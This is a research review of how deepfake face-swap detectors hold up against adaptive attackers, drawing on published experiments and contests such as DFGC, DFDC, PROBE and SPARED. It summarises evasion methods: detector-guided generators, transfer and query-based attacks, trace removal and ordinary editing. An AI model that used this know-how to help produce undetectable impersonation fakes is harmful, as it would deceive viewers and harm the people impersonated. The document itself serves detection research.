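The gain on Effort is the most interesting because the generator could not have learned that detector's particular weaknesses. As a control, Ye and colleagues also trained the same generator with rewards based on human preferences, and its score from Effort fell to 12.75 with one reward and 11.46 with the other. The gain therefore came from the detectors' guidance rather than from further training alone.

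But these are average probabilities, so they don't show what share of images pass a threshold. On average, Effort and OmniAID still rated the new images as more likely fake than real, even though the generator had trained on OmniAID's scores. Ye and colleagues did not retrain any of the detectors on the new images, so the experiment covers only frozen detectors.

Zhang, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *UniGenDet*, use a frozen detector in a different way. They never reward the generator for passing. Instead, they add noise to a real photograph, have the generator reconstruct it, and compare the generator's internal features with those the detector extracts from the clean photograph. The extra loss is

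1 − cos(h(g), f)

where g stands for the generator's features, f for the detector's, and h is a small network that converts one kind into the other. The aim is for the generator to represent an image in the way the detector represents a real one.

This made the images more lifelike as measured by Fréchet Inception Distance (FID), a common metric that compares the statistics of generated and real images, where lower is better. FID fell from 22.9 for the original model to 19.4 after joint training on generation and detection, and to 17.5 after the alignment stage. Some of the last improvement may come from more training on real photographs, because the comparison doesn't include a model that had the same training without alignment.

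Zhang and colleagues expect the alignment to make fakes harder to detect, but they do not report how many evade a detector. A lower FID is poor evidence of evasion, since an image with convincing statistics can still contain a small, regular trace that a detector finds easily.

They also credit the alignment stage with much of the detector's improvement from 40.5% to 98.0% accuracy. But 40.5% is the original model's score before either stage, so the comparison cannot separate the effects of the two stages.

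### Retraining on the new fakes

Cao and colleagues went on to retrain the detector. Their method, PROBE, first adjusts a generator until its images are hard for the detector, using the objective given earlier, and then trains the detector on those images along with real and ordinary generated ones. They measured balanced accuracy, the average of the accuracy on real images and the accuracy on fakes, over seven collections of test images. For one common network, it rose 14.6 points, from 63.5% to 78.1%. They then repeated both steps with the improved detector, which added 1.3 points in the second round and 0.7 in the third.

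Adding detector-guided images helped the network more than adding other images did, so the gain came partly from what the guided images contain and not only from having more training images. On five of the collections, the same network started at 62.9%. It reached 67.5% after adding ordinary images from the same generator, 70.6% after adding images with an attack applied to their pixels, and 76.0% after adding the detector-guided images.

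The shrinking gains do not show that the detector was beating the adjusted generator, because most of the test fakes came from other generators and none came from the adjusted generator after its last round. Cao and colleagues do not report what share of the adjusted generator's images still passed the detector. By the third round, it may have hardly fooled the detector, or it may have fooled each new detector as easily as the last, but with images that no longer helped the detector catch other generators' fakes. Cao and colleagues suggest that later rounds mostly revisit similar variations, which is consistent with either explanation.

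Retraining also helps only with fakes that resemble the new examples. On images from BigGAN, an older generator, the network's balanced accuracy was 50.0% before the first round and 49.4% after it, no better than guessing. Those images have a grid-like pattern that the guided ones lack. A larger network reached 95.0% on them, so the failure may be partly due to the detector. A defender who retrains on one attacker's face swaps could easily fail to detect another attacker's.

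### Fakes that pass because they are hardly fake

An attacker who edits real photographs can easily cheat by making only tiny edits, because an almost entirely genuine image gives the detector little to find. In *SPARED*, Bao, Guo and colleagues (2026) train an image editor against a detector in alternating rounds, using a reward designed to prevent the editor from doing this.

The editor receives a real photograph and an instruction, and a separate model scores how faithfully the edited image follows the instruction. If the score is below a set threshold, the editor gets no reward. Bao and colleagues call this condition a gate. If the edit passes, the reward is 1 when the detector misclassifies either image, and 0 when it correctly labels the original real and the edited version fake.

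They also trained the editor without the gate. Its edits then met the fidelity mark 9.6 percentage points less often, their median size shrank by 27%, and they fooled the frozen detector slightly more. By attack success alone, the editor had improved, but partly because it did less of the requested editing.

The real damage came when Bao and colleagues trained the next detector on these images. This table gives its accuracy on two outside collections, next to several other ways of continuing from the same first-round detector:

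| Further training | DeepfakeJudge-Detect | AnomReason-Deepfake |
|---|---|---|
| None | 72.1 | 85.72 |
| Same images for longer | 74.3 | 88.00 |
| Fresh images from the original editor | 73.7 | 86.84 |
| One round with a trained editor, no gate | 66.7 | 81.12 |
| One round with a trained editor and the gate | 76.0 | 87.58 |
| Two rounds with a trained editor and the gate | 79.5 | 92.18 |

Without the gate, the retrained detector caught 95.1% of the fakes in the first collection but correctly identified only 38.2% of the real images. It had been trained on barely edited photographs labelled "fake", so it tended to classify realistic pictures as fake. Random erasing carries a similar risk when it removes the whole forgery.

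When the gate was used, two rounds with the trained editor did better on both collections than longer training on old images or training on fresh images from the original editor, even though both alternatives used several times as much training. One round did better on the first collection but slightly worse than longer training on the second.

The gated reward also has a loophole. If the detector mistakes the untouched original for a fake, any edit that follows the instruction earns the full reward, however the detector classifies the edit. This could happen often, because the first-round detector misclassified about 41% of the real images in DeepfakeJudge-Detect. The editor's reward therefore doesn't reliably measure how many fakes pass. As with PROBE, the accuracies in the table are for other generators' images, so they don't show how many of the editor's own images still pass after retraining.

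Face swapping has an even simpler way to cheat. A generator that returns the target's frame untouched will pass any good detector, since the image is real. It has also swapped nothing. The identity penalty I exists to rule this out, but a penalty in a sum can be outweighed. Suppose one candidate has a fake score of 0.05 and an identity penalty of 0.6, because it hardly resembles the source. Another has a score of 0.6 and a penalty of 0.1. Leaving realism aside, these are the totals:

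| Weight on identity (μ) | Weak likeness, passes | Good likeness, caught |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.05 + 0.6 = 0.65 | 0.92 + 0.1 = 1.02 |
| 2 | 0.05 + 1.2 = 1.25 | 0.92 + 0.2 = 1.12 |

With a weight of 1, the image that passes the detector without showing the right person scores higher than the good likeness that the detector catches. With a weight of 2, the order reverses. If the score were gated on identity, the first image would score zero at either weight. An attack success rate for a detector-guided face swap therefore means little unless the researcher also reports how closely the faces match the source and how much of the frame has changed.

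### The missing comparison

A limited search found no experiment that trained the same face-swap generator against two detectors, identical except that only one used erasing, and compared the results. The closest match was a competition entry in *DFGC 2021* (2021), whose creators trained a face-swap model against a discriminator that kept learning from the model's outputs.

A proper test would use two detectors that differ only in whether parts of their training faces were erased. Researchers would train one copy of the same face-swap generator against each detector, with equal effort and the same requirements for realism and identity. They would then measure how many of each copy's swaps pass each detector. If detector B in the linear example is a fair model of training with erasing, swaps from the copy trained against the detector with erasing should often pass the detector without it,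 and the reverse should happen less often.

The researchers would also need to retrain both detectors on the new swaps and measure how many of those swaps still evade them, which neither PROBE nor SPARED reports. Another pair of detectors could hide random parts of the image at test time, with one generator trained against their average score across masks and another against their score on the full image alone. The second generator is the weaker attacker, and a defence that stopped only that one would share the flaw of many defences that later failed under adaptive attack.

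## What happened when face-swap makers and detectors competed?

In 2021, a group led by researchers at the Chinese Academy of Sciences ran a contest in which teams making face swaps and teams detecting them took turns. By the end, the typical detector did little better than guessing, while the best was still good at ranking fakes as more suspicious than real faces. The contest did not isolate the effect of erasing, but it produced a collection of fakes made to evade detection, and the organisers used it to test a well-known detector trained on partly erased faces.

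### The rules in 2021

The DeepFake Game Competition had six one-week phases, alternating between creation and detection. According to *DFGC 2021*, all teams worked from Celeb-DF. The organisers chose 1,000 frames from the test videos and specified whose face to swap into each, so every creation entry contained the same 1,000 swaps. Detection teams could train only on Celeb-DF's training videos and on new fakes they made from those videos.

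A detector's score was its average AUC over every entry on the previous creation leaderboard, with the same 1,000 real images for comparison each time. The organisers tested creators' fakes against every detector on the previous detection leaderboard. For the final ranking, they rescored the last fakes against the last detectors, because in practice a fake is usually made before the detector.

The creation score was

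identity + similarity + noise + 2 × (1 − average AUC)

The identity score measures how closely the swapped face matches the source, according to a face-recognition network. The similarity score is the structural similarity index (SSIM) between the fake and the original target frame, and the noise score falls as an image gets noisier. Lowering the detectors' average AUC from 0.9 to 0.6 earned a creator 0.6 points.

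As in the earlier example, a generator could score well under this formula by returning the target's frame untouched. That frame would have a similarity of 1 and an AUC of about 0.5, which gives 2 points before the noise score and any credit for identity. A swap with an identity of 0.6, a similarity of 0.9 and an AUC of 0.95 gets only 1.6. Entrants had to swap the faces, but the formula rewarded them for changing as little as possible. The winning team's last step was to filter out noise and paste only the face region back into the target frame, to raise its noise and similarity scores.

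### How the top creators evaded detection

The top three creation teams all built on FaceShifter, a published face-swap model. The winners adjusted it separately for each pair of people, which they say made the swaps much better at evading detectors. They also trained their own detector and used a one-step attack on it to add noise to the finished swaps.

The second-placed team trained the face-swap model itself. It kept one copy of FaceShifter fixed as a teacher and trained a second copy, the student, against a discriminator that kept learning from the student's latest images. The student's loss combined the usual detector term with the squared difference between the student's image and the teacher's. Staying close to the teacher preserved both realism and likeness, so this penalty served as both R and I in the general objective. The team also picked source photographs with matching poses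 and chose the best of three blending masks by hand, so its ranking cannot be credited to the training alone.

The third-placed team trained a separate network to add noise to the swapped face and penalized it for adding larger noise. The network was trained to fool five frozen detectors and five copies that kept learning. Zhao, Chen and Stamm had the most success with the same combination of frozen and updated opponents in their experiment on edited photographs.

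### Scores by phase

The creation and detection scores below are on different scales, and creation scores from different phases are not strictly comparable because the opposing detectors changed.

| Phase | Teams on the leaderboard | Best score | Median score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Creation 1 | 4 | 1.56 | 1.55 |
| Detection 1 | 15 | 0.98 | above 0.80 |
| Creation 2 | 10 | 2.58 | 2.39 |
| Detection 2 | 27 | 0.85 | 0.68 |
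| Creation 3 | 21 | 2.83 | 2.37 |
| Detection 3 | 28 | 0.94 | 0.60 |

The median detector got worse in every round, while the best detector's score fell to 0.85 and then recovered to 0.94. All three top detection teams had trained on new fakes of their own, and two had also trained on attacked images. The winning team added adversarial noise to three quarters of its training fakes and gave its network a separate output for attacked fakes.

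Some teams also had a good idea of which fakes to expect. The second-placed detection team also came second in the creation track, and the third-placed detection team won it. Both trained their detectors on FaceShifter fakes, the type that all the top creators were submitting. Each participant could also make up to ten entries a day and use the scores to see which changes helped. The last detection phase alone had 1,050 entries. The 0.94 therefore shows what a detector can do after a week of feedback on the fakes it has to catch, which few detectors get in practice.

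Creators had the same advantage, and lost it when the opposing detectors changed. When the organisers rescored the final fakes against the final detectors, the best creation score dropped from 2.83 to 2.42. Only the evasion term depends on the detectors, so if the same entry led both times, the detectors' average AUC on it rose by about 0.2.

Success in the contest was only weakly related to success at detecting fakes from other datasets. Across the detectors, AUC on the contest's fakes had a correlation of only 0.07 with AUC on DFDC's test videos and 0.19 with AUC on FaceForensics++. The highest AUC among the final detectors was 0.682 on DFDC and 0.732 on FaceForensics++.

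The top detectors' results don't clearly show whether erasing helps. The second-placed detector randomly erased facial features, using the DFDC winner's published code. But it also trained on three kinds of simulated forgery and classified an edge-filtered version of each face, so its result doesn't show how much the erasing contributed. The description of the first-placed detector doesn't mention erasing. The third-placed team tried CutMix and dropped it after disappointing results.

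### The DFDC winner meets the contest's fakes

The top two detectors in Facebook's 2020 DFDC competition had both trained on faces with parts missing. The winner, by Face-Cutout's co-author Selim Seferbekov, was a group of EfficientNet-B7 networks that judged 32 frames from each video. Ecosyste.ms' *A prize winning solution for DFDC challenge*, a copy of Seferbekov's notes, describes "cutout like" removal of artefacts, parts of the face and other areas of the image. The runner-up, team WM, used an attention-based method that finds the most informative parts of a face, then enlarges or drops them.

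Meta AI's *Deepfake Detection Challenge Results* (2020) lists this type of training, which drops parts of the face, among the common themes of the most successful entries. But it is unclear how much it contributed to their results. Dolhansky, Bitton and colleagues (2020), in *The DeepFake Detection Challenge (DFDC) Dataset*, give log losses of 0.4279 for the winner and 0.4284 for the runner-up. The third-placed team, whose description mentions MixUp instead of erasing, was close behind at 0.4345. None of them did well on videos collected from the internet. The winner's log loss on those videos was 0.66, hardly better than the 0.69 of a detector that always outputs 0.5.

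The organisers of the 2021 contest ran the two leading DFDC detectors on the fakes from the last creation phase, and on three other test sets. These are the AUCs:

| Test set | DFDC winner | DFDC runner-up |
|---|---|---|
| DFDC's own test videos | 0.984 | 0.985 |
| DFDC's videos from the internet | 0.717 | 0.724 |
| Celeb-DF | 0.904 | 0.950 |
| Fakes from the 2021 contest | 0.682 | 0.696 |

The last two rows are the most useful comparison. Both test sets took their real images from Celeb-DF, so the drop from 0.904 to 0.682 most likely comes from the fakes. Training with extensive erasing did not prepare the winner for them. The best contest detector, whose makers knew much more about the fakes in advance, reached 0.94 on the same fakes.

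It is much harder to say what part of the drop is due to deliberate evasion. A large share of the contest's fakes combined a newer face-swap method with adversarial noise, and new methods can cause a drop of this size by themselves. In *Improving Deepfake Detection by Mixing Top Solutions of the DFDC*, Trabelsi, Pic and Dugelay tested the DFDC winner on 2,000 videos made without any attack, half of them fakes of a type it had not trained on. Its accuracy was 75.24%, compared with 92.68% on DFDC's own test videos. The fourth-placed DFDC detector's accuracy hardly changed, from 92.58% to 92.04%.

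Also, the creators were trying to beat the other contestants, not these two detectors, so an attacker who targeted the DFDC winner might have done even better. And there was no copy of either detector trained without erasing to show whether erasing helped. Such a copy might have scored 0.60 on these fakes, which would mean it did, or it might have scored the same 0.68.

### Attacking the DFDC winner directly

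Hussain and colleagues had attacked only the third-placed DFDC entry. In *Adversarial Threats to DeepFake Detection*, Neekhara, Dolhansky and colleagues (2020) attacked networks from all of the top three. Using 100 fake and 100 real videos, they tried to make the networks label fakes as real and real videos as fake. Their white-box attacker could change each colour value by up to 16 levels out of 255.

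The attack made the networks, including the DFDC winner's, misclassify every video they had previously classified correctly. It also needed far smaller changes than were permitted. On average, the largest change to any colour value was about 1.8 levels for the winner's network and between 1.3 and 1.5 for the runner-up's two. The erasing did not protect these detectors from a white-box attacker using a dense perturbation.

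An attack on the third-placed network needed a change of about 3.3 levels, nearly twice as much as an attack on the winner, although both are EfficientNet-B7 networks. The third-placed network had been trained with MixUp. Yun and colleagues similarly found that, on ordinary pictures, MixUp protected a network against a weak attack better than cutout did. MixUp may explain the difference between the two DFDC entries, but they also used different face finders and differed in the rest of their training. Even a change of 3.3 levels is very hard to see.

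### The 2022 competition

*DFGC 2022* (Peng, Xiang and colleagues, 2022) describes a second contest, which was designed to be more realistic and used short videos instead of still images. Forty volunteers, matched in pairs, acted out the same film scenes, and creators swapped the faces within each pair. Five graduate students from the organisers' laboratory rated every clip from 1 to 5 on realism, video quality, expression, mouth movement and likeness. These ratings replaced the automatic similarity and noise scores, which had not always agreed with human judgement.

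Evasion was worth up to ten more points:

10 × (1 − average fake score)

where the average covers the three best detectors. An evasion score above 5 means that these detectors, on average, rated the clips as more likely real than fake.

Detection teams could train on any public dataset, but not on the contest's clips. They could use their own face swaps only if they published them during the contest. This ruled out much of what had worked in 2021. The organisers also compressed many of the clips and added clips from face-swap apps and YouTube to the final test.

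The winning detector had an AUC of 0.909 on the final test. With a threshold of 0.5, it missed 22% of the fakes. The sixth-placed detector had a respectable AUC of 0.845 but missed 71% of the fakes at the same threshold.

Two creation entries in the last round scored just above 5 for evasion. The overall winner used DeepFaceLab, a public face-swap tool, with better blending and a deblurring step but no adversarial noise. Only four of the 35 creation entries added such noise. For each of these, the same team also submitted an entry in the same round with the same listed methods but no noise. In three of the four pairs, the version with noise was easier to detect. In the last round, for example, the winning team scored 5.04 for evasion without noise and 4.44 with it. The paired entries may have differed in other ways, but Peng and colleagues also judge that the noise had little effect, and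 they suspect that video compression weakened it.

Realism seems to have been more useful. Across entries in the last round, its correlation with evasion was about 0.60. That fits the idea that a better fake leaves fewer traces, though a skilled team may just do well on both measures.

Erasing again showed no consistent advantage. Eight detectors completed the final test, and Peng and colleagues list the erasing of facial parts for those in second, sixth and eighth place. They list only flipping, noise and blur for the winner. The eighth-placed detector had the highest AUC on the contest's own clips, at 0.931, but only 0.451 on the clips from apps and YouTube, which is worse than guessing. The detectors also differed in their networks and training data, so the rankings are weak evidence about the effect of erasing.

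### Contests since 2022

A limited search found no later contest in which face-swap makers and detectors took turns. Organisers have tested one side at a time. Face swaps have also changed a lot. Celeb-DF's original fakes came from a single face-swap method. Its successor, *Celeb-DF++* (2025), adds seven others, along with 14 methods for animating faces. The scores from 2021 and 2022 therefore come from older generators and older detectors, and today's results could differ in either direction.

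*Adversarial Attacks on Deepfake Detectors* (Battiato, Casu and colleagues, 2025) describes a contest for attackers only, in which thirteen teams altered fake images to fool a fixed set of detectors while keeping each image close to the original. According to *MIG-COW* (2026), which used the same data, the images came from generators such as StyleGAN and Stable Diffusion, so they were not face swaps. Attacks that changed an image through a generator's internal representation did better than those that changed pixels directly.

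The third-placed team, Göller, Graner and colleagues (2025), found in *Team RoMa @ AADD-2025* that noise spread over the whole image fooled the public detectors more often than local patches did, and kept the image closer to the original. This weakens the case for erasing as a defence, since patches are the attack it is most likely to resist.

The next edition, IPLAB's *AADD-2026*, was closer to real conditions. It gave attackers 1,600 fake images and two of its eight detectors. The organisers then applied compression and social-media processing to the attacked images and scored them on the six detectors they had kept back. The winning score was almost twice the third-placed one (5,562 against 2,846), so the attacks differed widely in how well they worked under these conditions. The scores combine evasion with image similarity, so they aren't success rates.

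In a 2026 contest for detectors, described in *Robust Deepfake Detection, NTIRE 2026 Challenge*, Hopf, Timofte and colleagues (2026) tested entries on face swaps and animated faces degraded by noise, blur, compression and overlays. The best AUC on a private test set was 0.917, and the seventh-best was 0.762. The top teams used vision models such as DINOv3, which are much larger than the EfficientNets used in 2020 and learn general features from huge image collections before any training on fakes. None of the degradations was optimised against a detector, so these results are little evidence of how well detectors withstand adaptive attacks.

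The third-placed team took the opposite approach to the DFDC winner. It added random text to its training images but kept the text off the faces, so that the detector would learn from the areas with the most evidence.

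## How well does an attack work on a detector the attacker cannot see?

An attack made on one detector usually fails on another that the attacker has never seen. In the largest study of face-manipulation detectors, fakes altered to fool one detector fooled a different one only 7% or 20% of the time on average, depending on the attack. But if the attacker can make many versions of a fake and find out which ones pass, even surrogate detectors quite unlike the unseen one can be enough to get most fakes through.

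### Why an attack carries over

An attack transfers when it is made on one detector, the surrogate, and also works on another that the attacker cannot see, the target. Carlini and Farid's 2020 black-box attack relied on transfer.

An attack transfers only if both detectors respond to the same changes. In the earlier linear example, detector A used only the eyes and detector B used four features equally. An attacker who uses A as the surrogate lowers the eye feature by ε and has no reason to change the others. That lowers A's score by ε but B's by only ε/4. An attacker who uses B as the surrogate lowers all four features by ε, which lowers both scores by ε.

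Researchers often measure the match between two detectors by the angle between their gradients:

S = (g₁ · g₂) / (‖g₁‖ ‖g₂‖)

where g₁ and g₂ are the gradients of the two detectors' losses on the same image. S is 1 if the gradients point the same way and 0 if they are unrelated. For A and B it is 0.5, whichever of them is the surrogate, although the attack transfers fully in one direction and only a quarter as well in the other. So gradient similarity is a useful guide to transfer but does not settle it.

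The example also suggests that keeping the erasing secret could help the defender. If erasing turns a detector like A into one like B, an attacker who doesn't know about it may choose A as the surrogate and get only a quarter of the intended effect.

### Sixty detectors attacked through one another

Neekhara and colleagues had already studied transfer among detectors from the leading DFDC entries. Those detectors differed in their networks, face finders and augmentation all at once, so the results could not show which difference mattered. Mamede and colleagues built 60 detectors to separate such factors, combining six backbones (network designs), two kinds of pretraining (general object recognition or face recognition) and five sets of training fakes. The sets contained face swaps, animated faces, wholly generated faces, edited faces, or all four.

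They altered 2,000 fakes, made with 36 techniques, to fool each detector in turn, then tested the altered fakes on the other 59. They used two attacks, neither of which could change a colour value by more than 8 levels out of 255. One was a version of AutoAttack. The other used expectation over transformation so that its changes would still work after slight rotation, shifting, resizing or added noise. The table gives the average attack success rate in per cent.

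| Attacker's position | AutoAttack | Expectation over transformation | Either attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| White-box | 99.78 | 99.96 | – |
| One surrogate, averaged over all of them | 7.21 | 19.52 | – |
| Best result for each fake, dissimilar surrogates only | 29.71 | 62.59 | 64.48 |
| Best result for each fake, any surrogate | 91.90 | 90.01 | 96.37 |

The attacks nearly always fooled the detector they were made on, so the low figures in the second row come from poor transfer rather than weak attacks. Hiding the detector greatly reduces the success of an attacker who has one surrogate and one try.

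The third row excludes any surrogate that had the target's backbone or whose training fakes included all of the target's. That still left 30 surrogates for a target trained on one kind of fake. Each surrogate supplied two altered versions of every fake, one per attack, for a total of 60 versions per fake, or 80 for a target trained on all four kinds. Mamede and colleagues counted a success if any of these versions passed.

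That makes 64.48% an upper bound for this set of surrogates and attacks. To reach it, an attacker would have to submit one version after another and see the detector's verdict on each, or know beforehand which version would work. An attacker who publishes a single version without seeing any verdicts should expect a result closer to the averages in the second row, or somewhat better with a well-chosen surrogate. Other surrogates or a stronger attack might exceed 64.48%.

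If each of 60 attempts had an independent 5% chance of success, at least one would work on about 95% of fakes. The actual figure was much lower, which suggests that many surrogates succeeded on the same fakes or against the same weak targets.

Some of the targets were weak. The 60 detectors had an average AUC of 75.3% on a mixture of all the manipulations, although detectors trained on a single kind averaged 93.1% on that kind. If a weak detector only just catches a fake, a small change may be enough for the fake to evade it.

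### Which similarities help the attacker

Mamede and colleagues also compared pairs of detectors that shared one feature with pairs that didn't, holding the other features fixed. Each figure is the average increase in attack success, in percentage points, when the surrogate and target shared that feature.

| Shared feature | AutoAttack | Expectation over transformation |
|---|---|---|
| Backbone | 22.3 | 13.5 |
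| Pretraining | 9.4 | 21.3 |
| Training fakes | 3.2 | 19.0 |
| Broad type of network (convolutional or transformer) | 3.7 | 7.1 |

All eight increases were statistically significant. Mamede and colleagues suggest that detectors with the same backbone react similarly to small changes, while detectors trained on the same data learn some of the same cues. They think each attack exploits one of these similarities more than the other, but they did not measure the gradients, so this explanation is a guess.

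Pretraining poses the most awkward problem for defenders. Few developers train a network from scratch, and many start from the same few public models. An attacker who starts from a popular one has a fair chance of picking the same model as the target's developer without knowing anything about the target.

No group of detectors was reliably better as surrogates than as targets. For example, attacks made on detectors with face-recognition pretraining did not transfer significantly better to those with object-recognition pretraining than the other way round. This doesn't rule out one-sided transfer like that seen between A and B, because the groups did not differ in whether they used erasing.

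### Is it worth keeping an erasing scheme secret?

All 60 detectors were trained with the same flips, blurring, colour changes and compression, and none with erasing. Every surrogate therefore shared the target's augmentation, which may have helped the attacker. Transfer to a detector trained with a secret erasing scheme could be lower than these figures, because that detector would differ from the surrogates in one more way.

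The best evidence on this point comes from ordinary pictures. In *Why Does Little Robustness Help?*, Zhang, Hu and colleagues (2023) trained surrogates with and without cutout, then used them to attack other networks that had trained without it. Averaging their published success rates over four target networks, with a limit of 8 levels per colour value, gives these percentages:

| Surrogate's training | CIFAR-10 | ImageNette (ten ImageNet classes) |
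|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 81.1 | 27.1 |
| Mild cutout | 80.3 | 26.4 |
| Strong cutout | 65.4 | 23.2 |
| Strong CutMix | 19.1 | 7.9 |

Training the surrogate with mild cutout made almost no difference to how well its attacks transferred to a plain network, and strong cutout made them transfer less well. This contradicts the linear example, which implies that attacks from a surrogate trained with erasing, like B, should transfer at least as well as attacks from a surrogate trained without it. Zhang and colleagues find that all the augmentations they tested reduce gradient similarity, and they attribute this to the change in the training pictures. On CIFAR-10, most of the augmentations also made the network less smooth, meaning that its gradient changed more abruptly from one point to the next. An attack that follows such a gradient tends to fit the surrogate too closely.

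A defender cares more about the opposite case, in which the target used erasing and the surrogate did not. Zhang and colleagues say that their results with augmented targets support the same conclusions. If that holds for face-swap detectors, an attacker would lose little by using an ordinary surrogate, whether or not the defender used erasing, and so would gain little from learning about the erasing scheme. It may not hold, because their images show ten classes of objects, and the evidence of a face swap is much fainter than the shape of a dog or a truck.

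Secrecy may help the defender more when the detector also hides something at test time. In the one-step test of Random Mask, hiding the type of defence helped, but hiding which neurons were missing made almost no difference.

Mamede and colleagues conclude from the 64.48% that hiding the model and its data is not enough protection against an attacker who can test fakes on the detector. A defender may therefore do better to limit how many images one person can submit, and how much the response reveals, than to hide how the detector was trained. Such limits are difficult to impose on a social network, where an uploader learns the verdict by checking whether the post is still there.

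### Attacking several surrogates, or querying the target

An attacker who gets no feedback can at least avoid betting on one surrogate. Eddoubi, Ricker and colleagues (2025), in *RAID*, altered images to raise the average loss of seven detectors at once:

(1/7) (ℓ₁ + ℓ₂ + … + ℓ₇)

This resembles expectation over transformation, with a set of detectors in place of a set of random changes. A change that works on all seven is more likely to exploit a weakness that other detectors share. The resulting 216,000 images lowered the accuracy of every detector that Eddoubi and colleagues tested outside the seven. The fakes were wholly generated pictures, and the limit on the size of changes was four times that of Mamede and colleagues. Eddoubi and colleagues offer the collection as a quick test for new detectors, but they stress that it can only show that a detector is not robust. A detector that passes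 could still fail against an attack designed for it.

*Fragile Reconstruction* (2026) reports that attacks transfer similarly between detectors that judge a picture by how well a generator can reconstruct it. These detectors remained highly vulnerable even when the attacker knew neither their training data nor their method.

Other attackers query the target directly instead of using a surrogate. Levy and Liebmann (2024) tried this in a small student project, *Nearly Solved?*. They made random changes to frames from FaceForensics++, kept those that most lowered the detector's fake score, and combined and varied them over many rounds. About 70% of the fakes that one detector had caught then passed as real. That detector is an extreme version of detector B, since it scores tiny patches of the image separately and averages the results. Spreading the evidence this way gave it little protection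 against changes to every pixel. The same attack succeeded only about 30% of the time against a detector built on CLIP, a large model trained to match pictures with text. Levy and Liebmann attribute this to CLIP capturing the overall content of a picture. But the CLIP detector was only 60.5% accurate before the attack, so the lower success rate is little reason to prefer it.

### Adversarial training against transferred attacks

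Adversarial training has the best record of any defence against white-box attackers, and one might expect it to do even better against attackers with less knowledge. In *Deepfake detectors are DUMB*, Serrano, Umlil and Thomas tested it on five detectors against three attacks. They trained each detector on FaceForensics++, with attacked images making up a fifth of the training set. The table shows the percentage of attacked images that the detectors then misclassified.

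| Attacked images in training | FaceForensics++, same design as surrogate | FaceForensics++, different design | Celeb-DF, same design | Celeb-DF, different design |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 85.7 | 68.7 | 53.0 | 55.8 |
| Three attacks made on the detector's own design | 1.1 | 20.1 | 59.1 | 60.8 |
| Three attacks made on all five designs | 5.2 | 6.2 | 57.3 | 57.0 |

Adversarial training worked very well on familiar data, especially when the attacked images came from all five designs. On attacked Celeb-DF images, however, the detectors made slightly more mistakes than before. Serrano and colleagues suspect that the detectors had overfitted to the traces that attacks leave on FaceForensics++ images. The training did not harm ordinary detection, and AUC on unattacked Celeb-DF images rose from 79.8% to about 82%.

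In Serrano and colleagues' Celeb-DF tests, every surrogate and every target had trained on FaceForensics++, and only the attacked images came from Celeb-DF. Serrano and colleagues present these tests as the case where attacker and defender have different data, but the comparison by Mamede and colleagues is better evidence on that question because its surrogates were trained on different fakes from the targets. The Celeb-DF percentages also include images that the detector would have misclassified without any attack, and there must have been many of those. This is one reason the percentages look so much worse than Mamede and colleagues' averages.

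The 1.1% is weaker evidence than it looks because all the test attacks were made on the original detectors, before adversarial training. An adaptive attacker would expect this training and train the surrogate the same way, or attack the new detector directly if its parameters were available. Even without these steps, an unfamiliar attack undid much of the benefit. When Serrano and colleagues left one of the three attacks out of the training and then tested with that attack, the detectors misclassified 30% to 40% of the attacked FaceForensics++ images.

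### Removing traces without a target

An attacker can also try to remove the traces of forgery from a fake without using any existing detector. Liu, Chen and colleagues (2022), in *Making DeepFakes more spurious*, trained a network that takes a finished fake and returns a cleaned copy. It works much like the anti-forensic generators of 2021, except that it learned from three discriminators of its own instead of existing detectors. The discriminators looked for traces in the pixels, the frequencies and the fine noise. During training, each fake was paired with the real image most like it, so that the discriminators would learn to detect traces of forgery rather than differences in content.

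The test fakes were wholly generated faces, edited faces and face swaps, all only 128 pixels a side. Liu and colleagues tested six detectors in three conditions. These are the average percentages of fakes caught:

| Detectors' training | Fakes before cleaning | Fakes after cleaning |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 90.9 | 25.7 |
| With blurring, cropping, compression and noise | 92.4 | 43.2 |
| With cleaned fakes | 66.8 | 59.7 |

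Ordinary augmentation helped noticeably, though it was not designed for this attack and did not include erasing. This gives some reason to think that varied training images can help against an attacker who is not targeting a particular detector. The detectors still missed more than half of the cleaned fakes.

Retraining on the cleaned fakes raised detection to 59.7%, but the detectors then caught far fewer of the original fakes. Liu and colleagues think the cleaned fakes confused the detectors during training because they were so close to real images. That would mean the cleaning had removed real evidence, as a detector-guided generator might. The most resistant detector, which combines several kinds of frequency information, still caught 81% of the cleaned fakes, so some evidence remained. Liu and colleagues do not report how the retrained detectors did on real images, so it is hard to say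 how much the retraining achieved.

The face-swap results probably overstate how well both the detectors and the cleaning network perform. The 22,000 face-swap frames came from only 320 videos and were split at random between training and testing, so both had trained on frames nearly identical to the test frames. The cleaning network did clearly worse on swaps when it had trained only on generated and edited faces. This matters little in practice, because an attacker can always make more of their own fakes to train it on.

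### Ordinary image processing

The least demanding attack uses no surrogate and no training. For *WildFakeToolBench*, Li, Jiang and colleagues (2026) collected public photo-editing advice and had a language model turn it into 156 image-processing programs. They did not use any detector's verdicts to write the programs or choose their settings. They applied the programs to 105 generated pictures and tested six recent detectors.

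Most programs had little success. The average success rate on fakes that a detector had caught ranged from 3% to 23%, depending on the detector. The most successful program for each detector had a rate between 25% and 100%. Each rate reflects five tries per picture, because Li and colleagues tried five settings of each program and counted a success if any of them worked.

They also chose eight of the most successful programs and tried them in every combination, which gave up to 1,275 versions of each picture. On every detector they tested, at least one version passed for more than 80% of the pictures. As with the 64.48%, an attacker would need feedback to find the version that works. The 80% figure also somewhat overstates the attack's success, because Li and colleagues picked the eight programs by how well they did on the same pictures. Combining more programs did not reliably help, partly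 because the edits could cancel each other out or distort the picture too much.

None of these pictures was a face swap, and only about one in seven was a face portrait. Editing a whole frame could hide the seam of a swap, or it could leave the mismatch between the inner face and its surroundings intact, so the success rates on face swaps could be higher or lower.

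## What can an adaptive attacker change, and what can it not?

An adaptive attacker controls the image until it is submitted, including every pixel, the generator and the source footage. The attacker does not control what the defender does afterwards or already knows about the person in the image. A defender who hides parts of the image makes poor use of this advantage, because hiding can only remove evidence. The defender can gain new evidence by comparing the face with genuine photographs or asking a live caller to do something unexpected, although attackers have had some success against both.

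### Choosing what to submit

AUC measures how well a detector does on randomly chosen fakes, but an attacker can choose which fakes to publish. In the earlier example with four fakes, the detector's AUC was about 0.94, yet an attacker who needs only one fake can publish the one that already passes. An attacker who cannot see the detector's scores can rank the fakes with a surrogate detector.

An attacker impersonating a particular person has to use that person's face, but can often choose whose body to put it on. Mittal, Hegde and Memon (2022) observed in *GOTCHA* that a swap fits better when the two people's faces have a similar shape, and that a mismatch can leave stretched features or blending faults.

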